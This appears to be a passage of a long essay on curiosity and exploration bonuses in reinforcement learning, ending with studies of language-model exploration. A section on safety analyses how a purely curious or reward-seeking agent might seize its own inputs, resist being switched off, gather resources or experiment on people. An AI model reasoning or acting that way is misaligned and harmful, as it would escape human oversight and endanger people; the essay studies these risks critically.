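In *VIME* (2016), Rein Houthooft and colleagues stay close to the definition. They store a bell curve for each weight of the world model, with a best guess and a spread, where an ordinary network stores one number. Each observation shifts and reshapes the curves, and the agent's total reward is

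r + η × D(beliefs after, beliefs before)

where r is the extrinsic reward and η sets the size of the bonus. On a range of simulated control tasks, their agents did much better than agents that explored by simpler rules.

The method treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. According to *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), this makes it possible to approximate D in a single step of calculation. But the weights of a network work together, so the assumption is false, and it seems to make exploration worse. The experiments in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced these independent curves with a belief that tracks some of the connections between weights, and kept the rest of the learning system the same. Exploration improved considerably on all three tasks. Hou and colleagues say that methods of this kind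 need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to agents that take images as input.

### Several models that disagree

In 2019, Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed a substitute that needs less computation. They train several models on the same experience and reward the agent where the models' predictions differ. Plan2Explore, a 2020 system, uses this idea in an agent that plans with a world model. Its bonus is the variance of the models' predictions, averaged over all the numbers they predict.

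Suppose five models initially estimate the chance of heads in box C as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance is 0.08. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, after enough tosses all five estimates will be close to 0.7, and the variance will be almost zero. With a fair coin, they all end up close to 0.5. Each toss still produces surprise, measured as prediction error, in every model, but their predictions no longer differ, so the bonus disappears. Models trained to predict static likewise all learn the same featureless average.

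Rewarding an agent for finding places where its models disagree assumes that the models differ where they are ignorant, and that they have trained long enough to agree about noise. The five models that Joseph and colleagues use see identical data and differ only in their random starting weights. If all five make the same mistake, the agent gets no reward for going where it would discover the mistake. Early in training, the models also disagree about noise because they haven't yet settled on the average, so the agent is rewarded for seeking out noise.

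Joseph and colleagues call methods based on disagreement immune to noisy televisions "by construction", and their tests in grid worlds supported this. In Hou and colleagues' test with the simulated car, however, an agent with a disagreement bonus visited 91 per cent of the regions when there was no noise and only 61 per cent when it had a control that produced random readings. In *Beyond Surprise* (2024), Le, Do and colleagues gave agents a television that they could carry through a maze and watch at any time. The disagreement agent did no better than an agent without a bonus, which averaged about 0.85 out of a possible 1. Only the team's own method did better, at 0.9. It stores past surprises and rewards only those of an unfamiliar kind.

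### Counting the same discovery twice

An agent that plans with a world model imagines a sequence of steps, about 15 in Joseph and colleagues' experiments, and scores them before taking any. Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so a plan to toss the coin in box B twice would earn the bonus twice, although the second toss would teach nothing. An imagined route through a maze could also keep returning to one uncertain junction and collect the full bonus each time.

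Information gain for a whole plan doesn't have this problem, because it is the sum of what each step teaches given the steps before it. Joseph and colleagues approximate this sum with a reward that they call conditional information gain. For the second step of a plan it is

bonus = log(K₂₂ + N − K₁₂² ÷ (K₁₁ + N))

where K₁₁ and K₂₂ measure how much the models disagree at each step, K₁₂ measures how far the two disagreements are about the same thing, and N is an estimate of the noise. Suppose that K₁₁ and K₂₂ are both 4 and N is 1. If the disagreements are unrelated, K₁₂ is 0 and the bonus is log 5, or about 1.6. If they are identical, K₁₂ is 4 and the bonus falls to log 1.8, or about 0.6.

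The researchers found that a literal version of the idea hardly works. If five models stand for everything that might be true, the agent can only learn which of the five is right. That is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is less than it would learn from a hundred tosses of box C. One observation can settle the question and leave nothing to reward later in the plan. The formula avoids this by using only the total amount of disagreement at each step and ignoring its direction. Without that change, a simulated four-legged robot soon stopped reaching new parts of its maze. However, the change means the researchers can no longer prove that their reward sets a limit on the true information gain, so the case for the reward rests mostly on experiments.

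The researchers tested the new reward on twelve tasks, five times each, against six other bonuses. The agents received no extrinsic reward, and the researchers measured how often they solved a task by accident or how much of it they explored. In a chain of seven rooms without a television, the agent with the new reward succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. On a task picked at random, it had at least a 79 per cent chance of beating any given rival. But in a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, a bonus for spreading visits evenly succeeded about twice as often, though it became almost useless when the researchers added a television. Plan2Explore was quicker on an easy task. On a button puzzle with a television, a product of two older bonuses did best, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

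### Subtracting the noise

Training several models takes more computing power than training one. A single world model is enough if it can estimate how much of its own error will never go away. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to predict the next observation and also the typical size of its own squared error, σ̂². For each number in the observation, the bonus is

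bonus = (s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

where s is what the agent saw, ŝ is the prediction and η sets how much to subtract. To learn σ̂², training minimises, in its simplest form, the squared error divided by σ̂², plus log σ̂². A larger σ̂² makes mistakes cheaper but raises the second term, so the total is lowest when σ̂² matches the average squared error. For the fair coin both the squared error and σ̂² are 0.25, so with η at 1 the bonus is zero.

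In small grid worlds, a television that agents could switch on greatly reduced exploration by an agent rewarded for plain surprise but hardly affected one that subtracted noise. The results were similar in *Space Invaders* and *Super Mario Bros.* when one of the buttons replaced the screen with random photographs. Without the photographs, older bonuses such as random network distillation did better than subtracting noise. Hou and colleagues later found the method much weaker on the simulated car, where it covered 33 per cent of the regions when there was no noise and 13 per cent when there was. Most of these comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods, which often do much worse when other people test them.

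Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that was already part of a game. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent rewarded for surprise learned to leave and return repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. It explored much less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When the researchers subtracted the noise from the reward, the agent explored more and scored less.

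They suspect that mammals' brains do something similar, with the chemical acetylcholine signalling how much irreducible uncertainty to expect. They propose to test this on mice in a virtual corridor, where one zone would always send the animal to the same place and another would send it to a random place. If they are right, acetylcholine should stay high in the random zone however often the mouse visits it, but if it signals reducible uncertainty instead, it should fall in both zones as visits repeat. So far they have only simulated the two predictions.

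Subtracting predicted noise from the reward may remove too much. A network that is bad at predicting something will learn to predict large errors there, whether they come from chance or from what it hasn't yet learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their method fully separates the two, and that its noise estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where the agent most needs them.

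### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's own remedy, from 1991, was to reward improvement in the world model instead of its errors. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later also treated errors that shrink over time as what makes something interesting. In its simplest form, the reward for learning progress is

bonus = e(before) − e(after)

where e(before) is the model's error on an observation and e(after) is its error on the same observation once training has corrected it.

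Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this in a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows the agent a picture made of 200 black or white dots. In the learnable half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture. In the noisy half, the dots are random on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and has 35,000 steps. The table shows its world model's final prediction error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and how much time the agent spent among those cells late in training. Guessing one half for every dot would give an error of 7.07.

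| Bonus | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Surprise | 7.11 | 0% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network, given location | 2.22 | 53% |
| Random network, given picture | 6.84 | 1% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

Rewarding one-step progress did far better than rewarding surprise but worse than moving at random, on average and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single correction can reduce the error a lot in any cell, including a noisy one, so the reward scattered the agent's attention.

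Noise can produce apparent progress. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0), and each correction moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the result. After a head, the prediction becomes 0.55 and the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent earns 0.05. If the next toss is a tail, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495, and the agent earns slightly more. It earns something on every toss, for ever, because the bonus measures improvement on the result the model has just seen. For this simple learner, one-step progress is always a tenth of the surprise. But the first head made the model slightly worse at predicting new tosses, raising its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.2525. In a neural network, progress is less closely tied to surprise, which fits the better result in the table.

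The poor result compared with random moves is partly due to the grid, as Bhaskara and Wang point out. The grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half, so random moves soon reach it. They would do much worse in a maze.

### Comparing errors with the future or the past

Bhaskara and Wang's own bonus is based on the total progress a visit leads to. Suppose the model's error on a cell is 8 when the agent visits, and later training reduces it to 5, then 3, then 2. The total progress is (8 − 5) + (5 − 3) + (3 − 2) = 6, which is the first error minus the last because the intermediate errors cancel. The bonus should therefore be the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. Plain surprise and one-step progress are special cases of this bonus. Plain surprise assumes the final error will be zero, and one-step progress uses the error after one correction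 as the final error.

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second, smaller network called the critic learns to predict it from the errors that remain after each correction. The critic pools evidence from many visits and similar cells, so one lucky correction matters much less. The error on learnable cells fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the critic, compared with 34,400 with one-step progress.

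The grid made the noise level easy for the critic to learn in two ways. Once the model predicts one half for every dot, its error is the same on every random picture, so the noise level is a single constant. The critic got within 5 per cent of it in 400 steps. The noise also filled whole columns, and the critic's input was the cell's row and column, so it could learn about many cells from a few visits. A version that kept a separate estimate for each cell needed 25,300 steps to bring the error below 3.

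The last column of the table is also puzzling. The agent with the visit-count bonus spent more time among learnable cells than the random agent, yet its error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent on static, but the random agent spent more time there. Perhaps the order of the visits matters, or training on static damages what the network has already learned. Either way, a good bonus probably has to do more than keep the agent away from noise.

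Hou and colleagues compare the present error with the past. In their method, learning progress monitoring, a second network predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest round of training. The bonus is

bonus = (predicted old error) − (current error)

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. The current error comes from an observation that the model hasn't trained on yet, so the trick that rewarded the coin's watcher doesn't work here. On static the old and new errors are equal on average, and the bonus averages zero.

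Hou and colleagues call this reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem is weaker than that. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger reward for a less informative observation.

The experiments are encouraging. On pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, the bonus faded for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The bonus in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to fade and was higher for the random pairs until then. In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, the agent visited about 1,348 on average across versions with and without noise, 7.6 per cent more than with the next best bonus. The researchers also tested the agent on Atari games, with and without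 random photographs that it could trigger, and it scored highest in four of six comparisons.

On the simulated car, adding the noisy control reduced the agent's coverage from 77 per cent to 67. This was the smallest drop of any method, partly because the agent started lower than the one with the disagreement bonus, which fell from 91 to 61. The difference between 67 and 61 is well within the variation between runs. Disagreement would have been the better choice if little noise was expected.

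### Not yet learned, or not learnable?

An agent that sees a strange picture in a new room can't tell whether the picture is fixed or random without looking again. It can guess from similar rooms, as the critic did with columns, but the guess is least reliable when the agent has seen no similar rooms. Every method above therefore has to reward the agent for some noise before it can stop doing so.

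Progress is also slow to measure. If someone's success rate in a guessing game with two answers rises from 50 per cent to 60, an observer would need about 200 guesses from before the improvement and 200 from after it to be reasonably confident that this wasn't luck. Many subjects improve more slowly than that, and an agent in a large environment may never meet the same situation 400 times.

Slow learning also causes another problem, because a learner can make no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly improve. During the flat stretch, Hou and colleagues' bonus is about zero, because the old and new errors are equal. The critic's bonus shrinks as well, because the critic learns that the error stays the same after each correction. With either method, the agent can therefore give up on something it would have learned if it had continued. Bhaskara and Wang see an advantage in this,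 because an agent with a small network shouldn't waste time on what that network can't learn. But then what counts as "noise" depends partly on the learner. The agents that kept firing at walls would be right to lose interest in the results only if they had no hope of learning the physics.

### Learning what doesn't matter

Suppose an agent can measure information gain perfectly and finds a warehouse with a million sealed envelopes, each holding a card with a number from one to six. The numbers never change, so there is no noise, and opening an envelope teaches the agent about 2.6 bits, nearly as much as a hundred tosses from box C. If no other source gives a higher reward, the agent will open every envelope.

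The pictures in the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid are shifted copies of one random pattern, and they differ from the noise in the other half mainly in that they stay the same. An agent that does well has learned to predict meaningless dots. This cleanly tests whether the agent can tell fixed pictures from random noise, which is what Bhaskara and Wang wanted to measure, but it doesn't test whether the agent can find things worth predicting.

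Adding extrinsic reward helps only a little. The designer can choose a small weight for the bonus so that the agent leaves the warehouse sooner, but the same weight applies to every bit. One of the million cards might show the number of the door that leads out of the warehouse, but the agent would earn the same 2.6 bits for reading it as for any other card. The value of information would distinguish useful bits from useless ones, but calculating it requires knowing the agent's goal and planning how each fact might help achieve it.

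## What would an agent do that wanted only knowledge?

The usual curiosity bonuses reward agents for some things that a lover of truth would avoid, even though an agent that opened a million envelopes just to read the numbers might seem to love truth more than any person does.

On the agent's first visit to the lamp of brightness 0.8 in the maze, its world model predicted 0, so the agent earned a reward of 0.64 for its surprise. Later visits earned much less. If the chamber also had a button that reset the world model to its untrained state, the agent could press it after every visit and earn 0.64 each time. It would then get more reward by staying ignorant than by learning.

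Rewarding progress doesn't help. The agent earns 0.48 on its first visit, which cuts the squared error from 0.64 to 0.16, and it can earn that again by pressing the button. It can also earn more if its world model starts out worse. If the model began by predicting 0.7, the squared error would be 0.01, and the agent could earn at most 0.01 from the lamp. If the model began at 0, the agent could earn 0.64 in total, though someone who wanted the truth about the lamp would rather start at 0.7.

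An agent rewarded for surprise can keep collecting reward from a screen of static, because its predictions stay wrong. The bonus may still be a fair model of the pleasure of finding out. People who have finished a good detective novel sometimes wish they could read it again for the first time, but they don't usually wish they were wrong about the murderer. A standing desire for truth differs from that pleasure because it is a desire to have true beliefs, not to keep acquiring them.

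### Turning the mug

A different complaint is that intrinsic rewards send an agent back to whatever earned them. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a picture of a mug whose writing is out of view. A reader who wonders what the mug says turns the page to see the other side rather than staring at the picture. What makes people curious is usually different from what satisfies their curiosity, but attaching a bonus to a situation treats them as the same.

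Ady and colleagues call the wish to learn one particular thing "specific curiosity", and they want machines to have three of its properties. It is directed, since a curious person does whatever seems likely to produce the answer. It stops when the person has the answer. People also seek it out, for example by picking up a mystery novel. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper, adds transience and coherent long-term learning.

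The longer paper also explains how someone can aim at something they don't know. A reader comes across a description of an odd splash of dark fluid on a white wall. She can think about how the fluid got there without knowing how, because she knows what fluids and walls are. This is close to Whitcomb's view that curiosity requires only ideas of the things a question is about. She also knows roughly what would count as an answer, so she can read on or ask a friend who has finished the book. A surprise bonus measures how badly the agent predicted a screen, but it doesn't indicate what the agent would need to see next.

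The complaint goes a little too far, because some bonuses do stop. An agent gains no more information from an envelope after the first look, for example. Some machines also direct their exploration. Ady and colleagues mention Go-Explore, which returns to a chosen place and explores from there. But an agent that plans for information has no attachment to any particular question, so it would drop the question of the dark fluid as soon as something more informative turned up, unless finishing the inquiry was the best plan.

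The researchers' own test used an 11 by 11 grid. When the agent reached the central square, the program picked a target near the top and gave the agent temporary values that led it straight there, then deleted them when it arrived. A separate, lasting set of values recorded the agent's long-term preferences. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square gained the most value in the lasting set and the targets gained little, so the agent learned to seek out the place that made it curious rather than the places that had satisfied it. However, the researchers had written into the program which square provoked curiosity and what would satisfy it. They did not attempt the harder problem of making an agent that recognises for itself what it doesn't know.

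### An agent that seeks only information

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed the first ideal agent whose only goal is knowledge. He wanted it to explore its world completely and in the best possible way, without a teacher to hand out rewards. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to worlds that involve chance in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013).

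The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, which in the most ambitious version includes every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler worlds more weight. A world whose shortest program takes 10 bits gets a weight of 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. As observations arrive, the agent shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted them. It chooses the plan with the highest value over its whole remaining lifetime, and the two versions define value differently:

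2011 version: average of log₂[1 ÷ ξ(x)]

2013 version: average of log₂[ν(x) ÷ ξ(x)]

Here x is everything the agent would observe under the plan, ν(x) is the probability of x in a particular possible world, and ξ(x) is the agent's own probability of x, the weighted average of ν(x) over all the worlds. The 2011 formula is expected surprise and the 2013 formula is expected information gain.

Suppose that the agent is undecided between two worlds, and that pulling a lever shows a red light in one and a blue light in the other. Whichever light appears, its probability was 1 in the true world and 1/2 by the agent's estimate, so both formulas give the lever 1 bit. A television shows one of 16 random pictures, each with a probability of 1/16 in both worlds and so by the agent's estimate too. The 2011 formula gives the television 4 bits and the 2013 formula gives it log₂ 1, which is 0. Jan Leike's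 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that the two formulas always agree if nothing in the world happens by chance. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television for ever.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises the proofs about what these agents learn in the long run. In every computable world without chance, both agents eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. The 2013 agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An ideal reward-seeker with the same starting beliefs learns how good its own way of behaving is, but in general it never learns what would have happened if it had behaved differently. The knowledge-seeker has a reason to find out,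 because it gains information from actions whose results it can't predict.

Orseau also claims that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked. He and Mark Ring had argued that some advanced reward-seekers would take control of their own inputs and feed themselves reward. A knowledge-seeker gains nothing that way, since it already knows what it would feed itself. For the same reason, the ideal agent should have no use for the button in the lamp chamber. It values a plan by what the plan would add to its beliefs, and it already expects a brightness of 0.8. But the theory assumes that nothing can alter the agent's mind or memory. Orseau stressed in the interview that real machines won't have this protection, and that an agent would find it hard to notice if something else rewrote its memory.

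He also warned against confusing knowledge-seeking with the wish to predict everything correctly. An agent that only wanted correct predictions could jump into a pit where it would see the same thing whatever it did, and so never be wrong again. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent avoids inescapable traps because there is nothing to learn in them. A desire only to avoid error might explain why people mind guessing about dust, but it would not keep an agent out of the pit.

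But it can only avoid traps that it recognises. In *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, Aslanides notes that any agent will struggle if it doesn't know in advance which actions lead to traps. He describes the agents as attempts to define rational behaviour "if computation weren't an issue". Leike and Hutter proved that a program can produce a series of plans that eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, but can never determine that it has settled. Their result for the exactly optimal plan is weaker, and leaves open the possibility that no ordinary computer could even approach it. The agents can show what the pursuit of knowledge alone would favour, but nobody could build one.

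### Trying everything

Some ideal agents seek reward but explore as knowledge-seekers do when there is enough to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces one of them, Inq, and describes it as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". But in any computable world, Inq's expected reward is guaranteed to eventually approach the best that any agent could get from the same position.

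Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about such agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. For an asymptotically optimal agent, any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never again has a recurring, recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing it. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the real world offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward for ever.

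To sketch the proof, suppose the agent has pressed a red button nine times without any benefit. In some computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, the tenth press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up after nine presses would do badly in that world, and the guarantee covers every computable world. The same argument applies after each further failure, so if the agent keeps getting chances to press the button, it must press it infinitely often. If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 presses is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, and this falls towards zero with further presses.

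If the event is the agent's own destruction, the only alternative is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. They admit that the word would be silly for a chess program, which never had that ability, but argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose it only by losing many other abilities too. Their example is pens, which mental hospitals know patients can use to harm themselves. The argument is plausible, but "incapacitated" is an interpretation of the theorem, not something they prove.

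The best way to avoid this fate is to give up the guarantee. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. An ideal reward-seeker can also decide by calculation to leave a possibility untested. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date never comes. With later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, one early try is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying. But after a failure at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent sensibly stops trying, although the action may still give a reward of 1 someday.

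The theorem concerns reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that wants only knowledge. It isn't obvious that such an agent is much safer, though. It avoids traps it can foresee, but it wants to find out what an unfamiliar button does, and the button could turn out to be a trap.

### Would a curious machine spare people?

Elon Musk used knowledge-seeking in a public argument about AI safety when he introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. His theory was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system were probably less interesting than people, even taken together. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred building a "maximally curious" AI to programming morality into one, which he said requires judgment calls.

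The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 17 July 2023 with Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, in which he appreciated Musk's concern about the dangers but opposed the plan. A forum post called *maximal curiousity is not useful* objects that people usually want truth because it helps them pursue their other goals. If an AI wanted truth for the same reason, its treatment of people would depend on those other goals, so its curiosity would reveal little about how it would treat them. Musk's argument therefore requires an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake, more than anything else.

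Even a superintelligence that wanted only knowledge would compare people with whatever else it could make from the matter and energy they use, rather than with asteroids. It could make telescopes, particle accelerators or a society of other AIs, and it might well find people more interesting than a barren moon but less interesting than any of these.

An agent's interest can also run out, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. Nor does studying a species require all of its members, just as pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people. Musk could reply that each person is different and that human history keeps producing new things. This is a fair point, and it gives the AI some reason to leave people alone, since people in a laboratory would not produce the same history. But it is a reason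 to preserve only what is still informative, and most people's daily lives are probably no more informative to a superintelligence than dust counts are to a person.

The larger problem is that being interesting does not reliably protect people from harm. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment so that it could observe the disease. The men were valuable to the study because their illness went untreated. Intervening is also often a better way to learn than watching, so an agent that wants to predict the results of every action it could take has some reason to cut off a city's water and see what happens.

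Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes this worse for the agents it covers, because it applies to any event, not just the agent's own destruction. One such event is the death of the last human being. In a world with no heaven, if an agent explores enough to have the guarantee, either that death will eventually happen, through the agent's actions or some other cause, or the agent will lose the ability to cause it. The agent need not be hostile to people. The theorem gives no date and concerns agents that explore forever, so it isn't a forecast about any real system. But it shows that unlimited exploration does not by itself protect people.

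There is a better argument for Musk's view, which he doesn't seem to have made. A knowledge-seeker avoids traps because they cut off future learning, and human extinction would cut off everything anyone could have learned from living people. An agent that was unsure what people could still teach it might therefore be careful with them. This reason for patience would weaken as the agent learned more, and it wouldn't stop the agent from confining people or experimenting on some of them. The agent would also have a reason to protect itself and gather resources, since it can't learn anything after being switched off. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that a related reward, for having a lot of control over what happens next, often leads to power-seeking.

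Musk has since sounded less sure of the outcome. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. His remark shows that someone can badly want to see what happens to people even if it doesn't go well for them.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer approach to exploration in which the agent, called Mentee, never explores on its own. Its curiosity instead affects when it asks for help. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor, who might be a human, choose the next action. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the chance of its deferring falls to zero. The trade-off is that Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best possible behaviour.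 Because the mentor's values determine what Mentee tries, the mentor must be someone who wouldn't do the terrible things that people fear from reckless exploration, but doesn't have to be an expert or able to recognise every danger.

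## Do today's language models look for information for its own sake?

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Unlike Orseau's knowledge-seeker, it doesn't ordinarily get a reward for finding things out. If it looks for information anyway, it may do so only because the information helps with its task.

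Three kinds of behaviour together would be good evidence that a language model looks for information for its own sake. The model would choose the more informative of two actions that serve the task equally well. It would do this across many subjects, not just in one such as computer programming. And it would sometimes give up points or time to get information, as the students in Kang's study gave up tokens.

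A model's statement that it is curious is not evidence of this kind. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) describes giving language models a standard personality questionnaire that includes the item "I see myself as someone who is curious about many different things". A model trained on millions of people's descriptions of themselves can agree with that sentence whether or not it is curious. Even in people, the questionnaire that Whatley and colleagues used was a poor guide to curiosity about particular questions.

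The Horizon Task, a game that psychologists use with people, would make a better test. As *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes it, a player chooses between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so that the player sees either two results from each machine, or one result from one machine and three from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

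Suppose machine A has given 50 points once, while machine B has given 48, 50 and 52. The averages are equal, but another pull of A would teach the player more. As with the two levers, that information is useless on the last choice, so a player who still prefers A then may want it for its own sake. The experimenter could lower the points A gives to see how many the player would give up for the information. The player could also prefer A in the hope of a very high score, which is possible because the player knows less about that machine. A stricter version would fix the number of points the player receives and let the player choose only which machine's next result to see.

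### Questions in conversation

Counting the questions that models ask people looks like the most direct measurement. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, examined four public collections of conversations with AI assistants. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it asked about a gap in knowledge, a cause, a further possibility, the user's own assumptions, someone else's point of view or a hypothetical change of circumstances. Questions such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" did not count. GPT-5 mini, a language model, classified the questions and agreed with human annotators 92 per cent of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

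Only 17 to 28 per cent of the questions qualified, depending on the collection. In one of the four collections, people had written the assistant's replies, so not all of these questions came from models. GPT-4 and Claude models had relatively high rates, and some older open models had low ones. The researchers don't treat this as a ranking because the models had talked to different people about different things.

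Borah and colleagues warn that they measured curiosity expressed in conversation, not an inner state, and that their collections may miss changes in newer models. Questions like "What assumptions are you making?" also may not show curiosity, since a tutor can ask them for the pupil's benefit without any interest in the answer. In a small pilot, instructions to ask such questions elicited them, as one would expect if they were a matter of conversational style.

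Their study of people's opinions of the questions fits this reading. Fifty participants compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question as replies to the same message. They mostly preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking. So a developer could have good reason to train a model to ask such questions even if the model had no use for the answers.

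An earlier study, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025), compared questions written by models with questions people asked on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, across 18 countries and 16 topics. The researchers told six models to imagine coming from each country, write questions on each topic and rank the topics by how curious people there would be about them.

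The models showed smaller differences between countries than people did. On measures of how questions are phrased, such as how ambiguous or open-ended they are, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.079 for people and 0.029 for the models. The models were closest to people in Western countries. Their topic rankings were also a poor match for what people had asked about most. The highest correlation with the human ranking was 0.17, for the small LLaMA-3-8b model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had correlations of −0.29 and −0.22, so their rankings tended slightly towards the reverse order.

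This is useful evidence about how well models imitate human curiosity, but the prompts asked them to imitate it. A novelist with no interest in bees could still write convincing questions for a character obsessed with beekeeping. The human data also have problems, because the researchers measured interest in a topic by the number of questions about it and translated many of the questions by machine.

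### Staying with the first machine

Slot-machine problems reveal more because the model has to act. Researchers first asked whether a model could explore at all when exploring would earn it more reward. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested models that learn only from the text in front of them, with no change to their weights, and found that at the time they mostly could not. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) summarises that finding as robust exploration being rare, and reviews the work that followed. In one 2025 study, models that reason before answering behaved more like people in simple, unchanging problems, but still struggled to direct their exploration in complicated ones. In another, a model did much better when researchers had it explicitly carry out a classical exploration method than when they relied on prompting alone.

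In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) made gathering useful information the whole task, and most models still struggled. Models with stronger reasoning explored better, which suggests that these studies partly measure skill.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) compared people with three models, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, in a game of repeated choices between options X and Y. When both options were equally likely to give a reward, people split their choices almost evenly, 49 per cent to 51, while the models nearly always began with X and stayed with it. With settings that favoured each model's most likely answer, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after about 3 per cent of unrewarded choices and GPT-4.1 after about 9 per cent. When one option was clearly better, the models chose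 it at least 95 per cent of the time and seldom checked the other.

Sticking to the better option makes sense once there is enough evidence that it is better. Sticking to X because it came first is harder to defend, although it didn't reduce the expected reward when the options were equal. A model that looked for information for its own sake would presumably have tried Y more often, since doing so wouldn't have reduced the expected reward either. The researchers could make the models switch more by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choices more random, but that is the same kind of exploration as choosing doors in the maze at random.

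Models also write about exploring without doing much of it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning. The researchers scored how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore, then checked whether the model's next choices were rarer or less like its earlier ones. Neither measure correlated with the score. A third measure, how much the choices widened the range the model had covered, had a weak positive correlation with it. When the researchers gave the model a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations were positive. It seems that the models acted on their plans but were bad at telling which choices would be new. Ady and colleagues left unsolved the similar problem of getting an agent to recognise for itself what it doesn't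 know.

### The answer in the next file

In all these games the model knows what it can find out, but curiosity in people often starts with something they weren't looking for, such as Grimm's piece of paper lying face down on a library desk. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested something similar with agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the results and carry on. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, usually as a file called "solution.sh" in its working folder.

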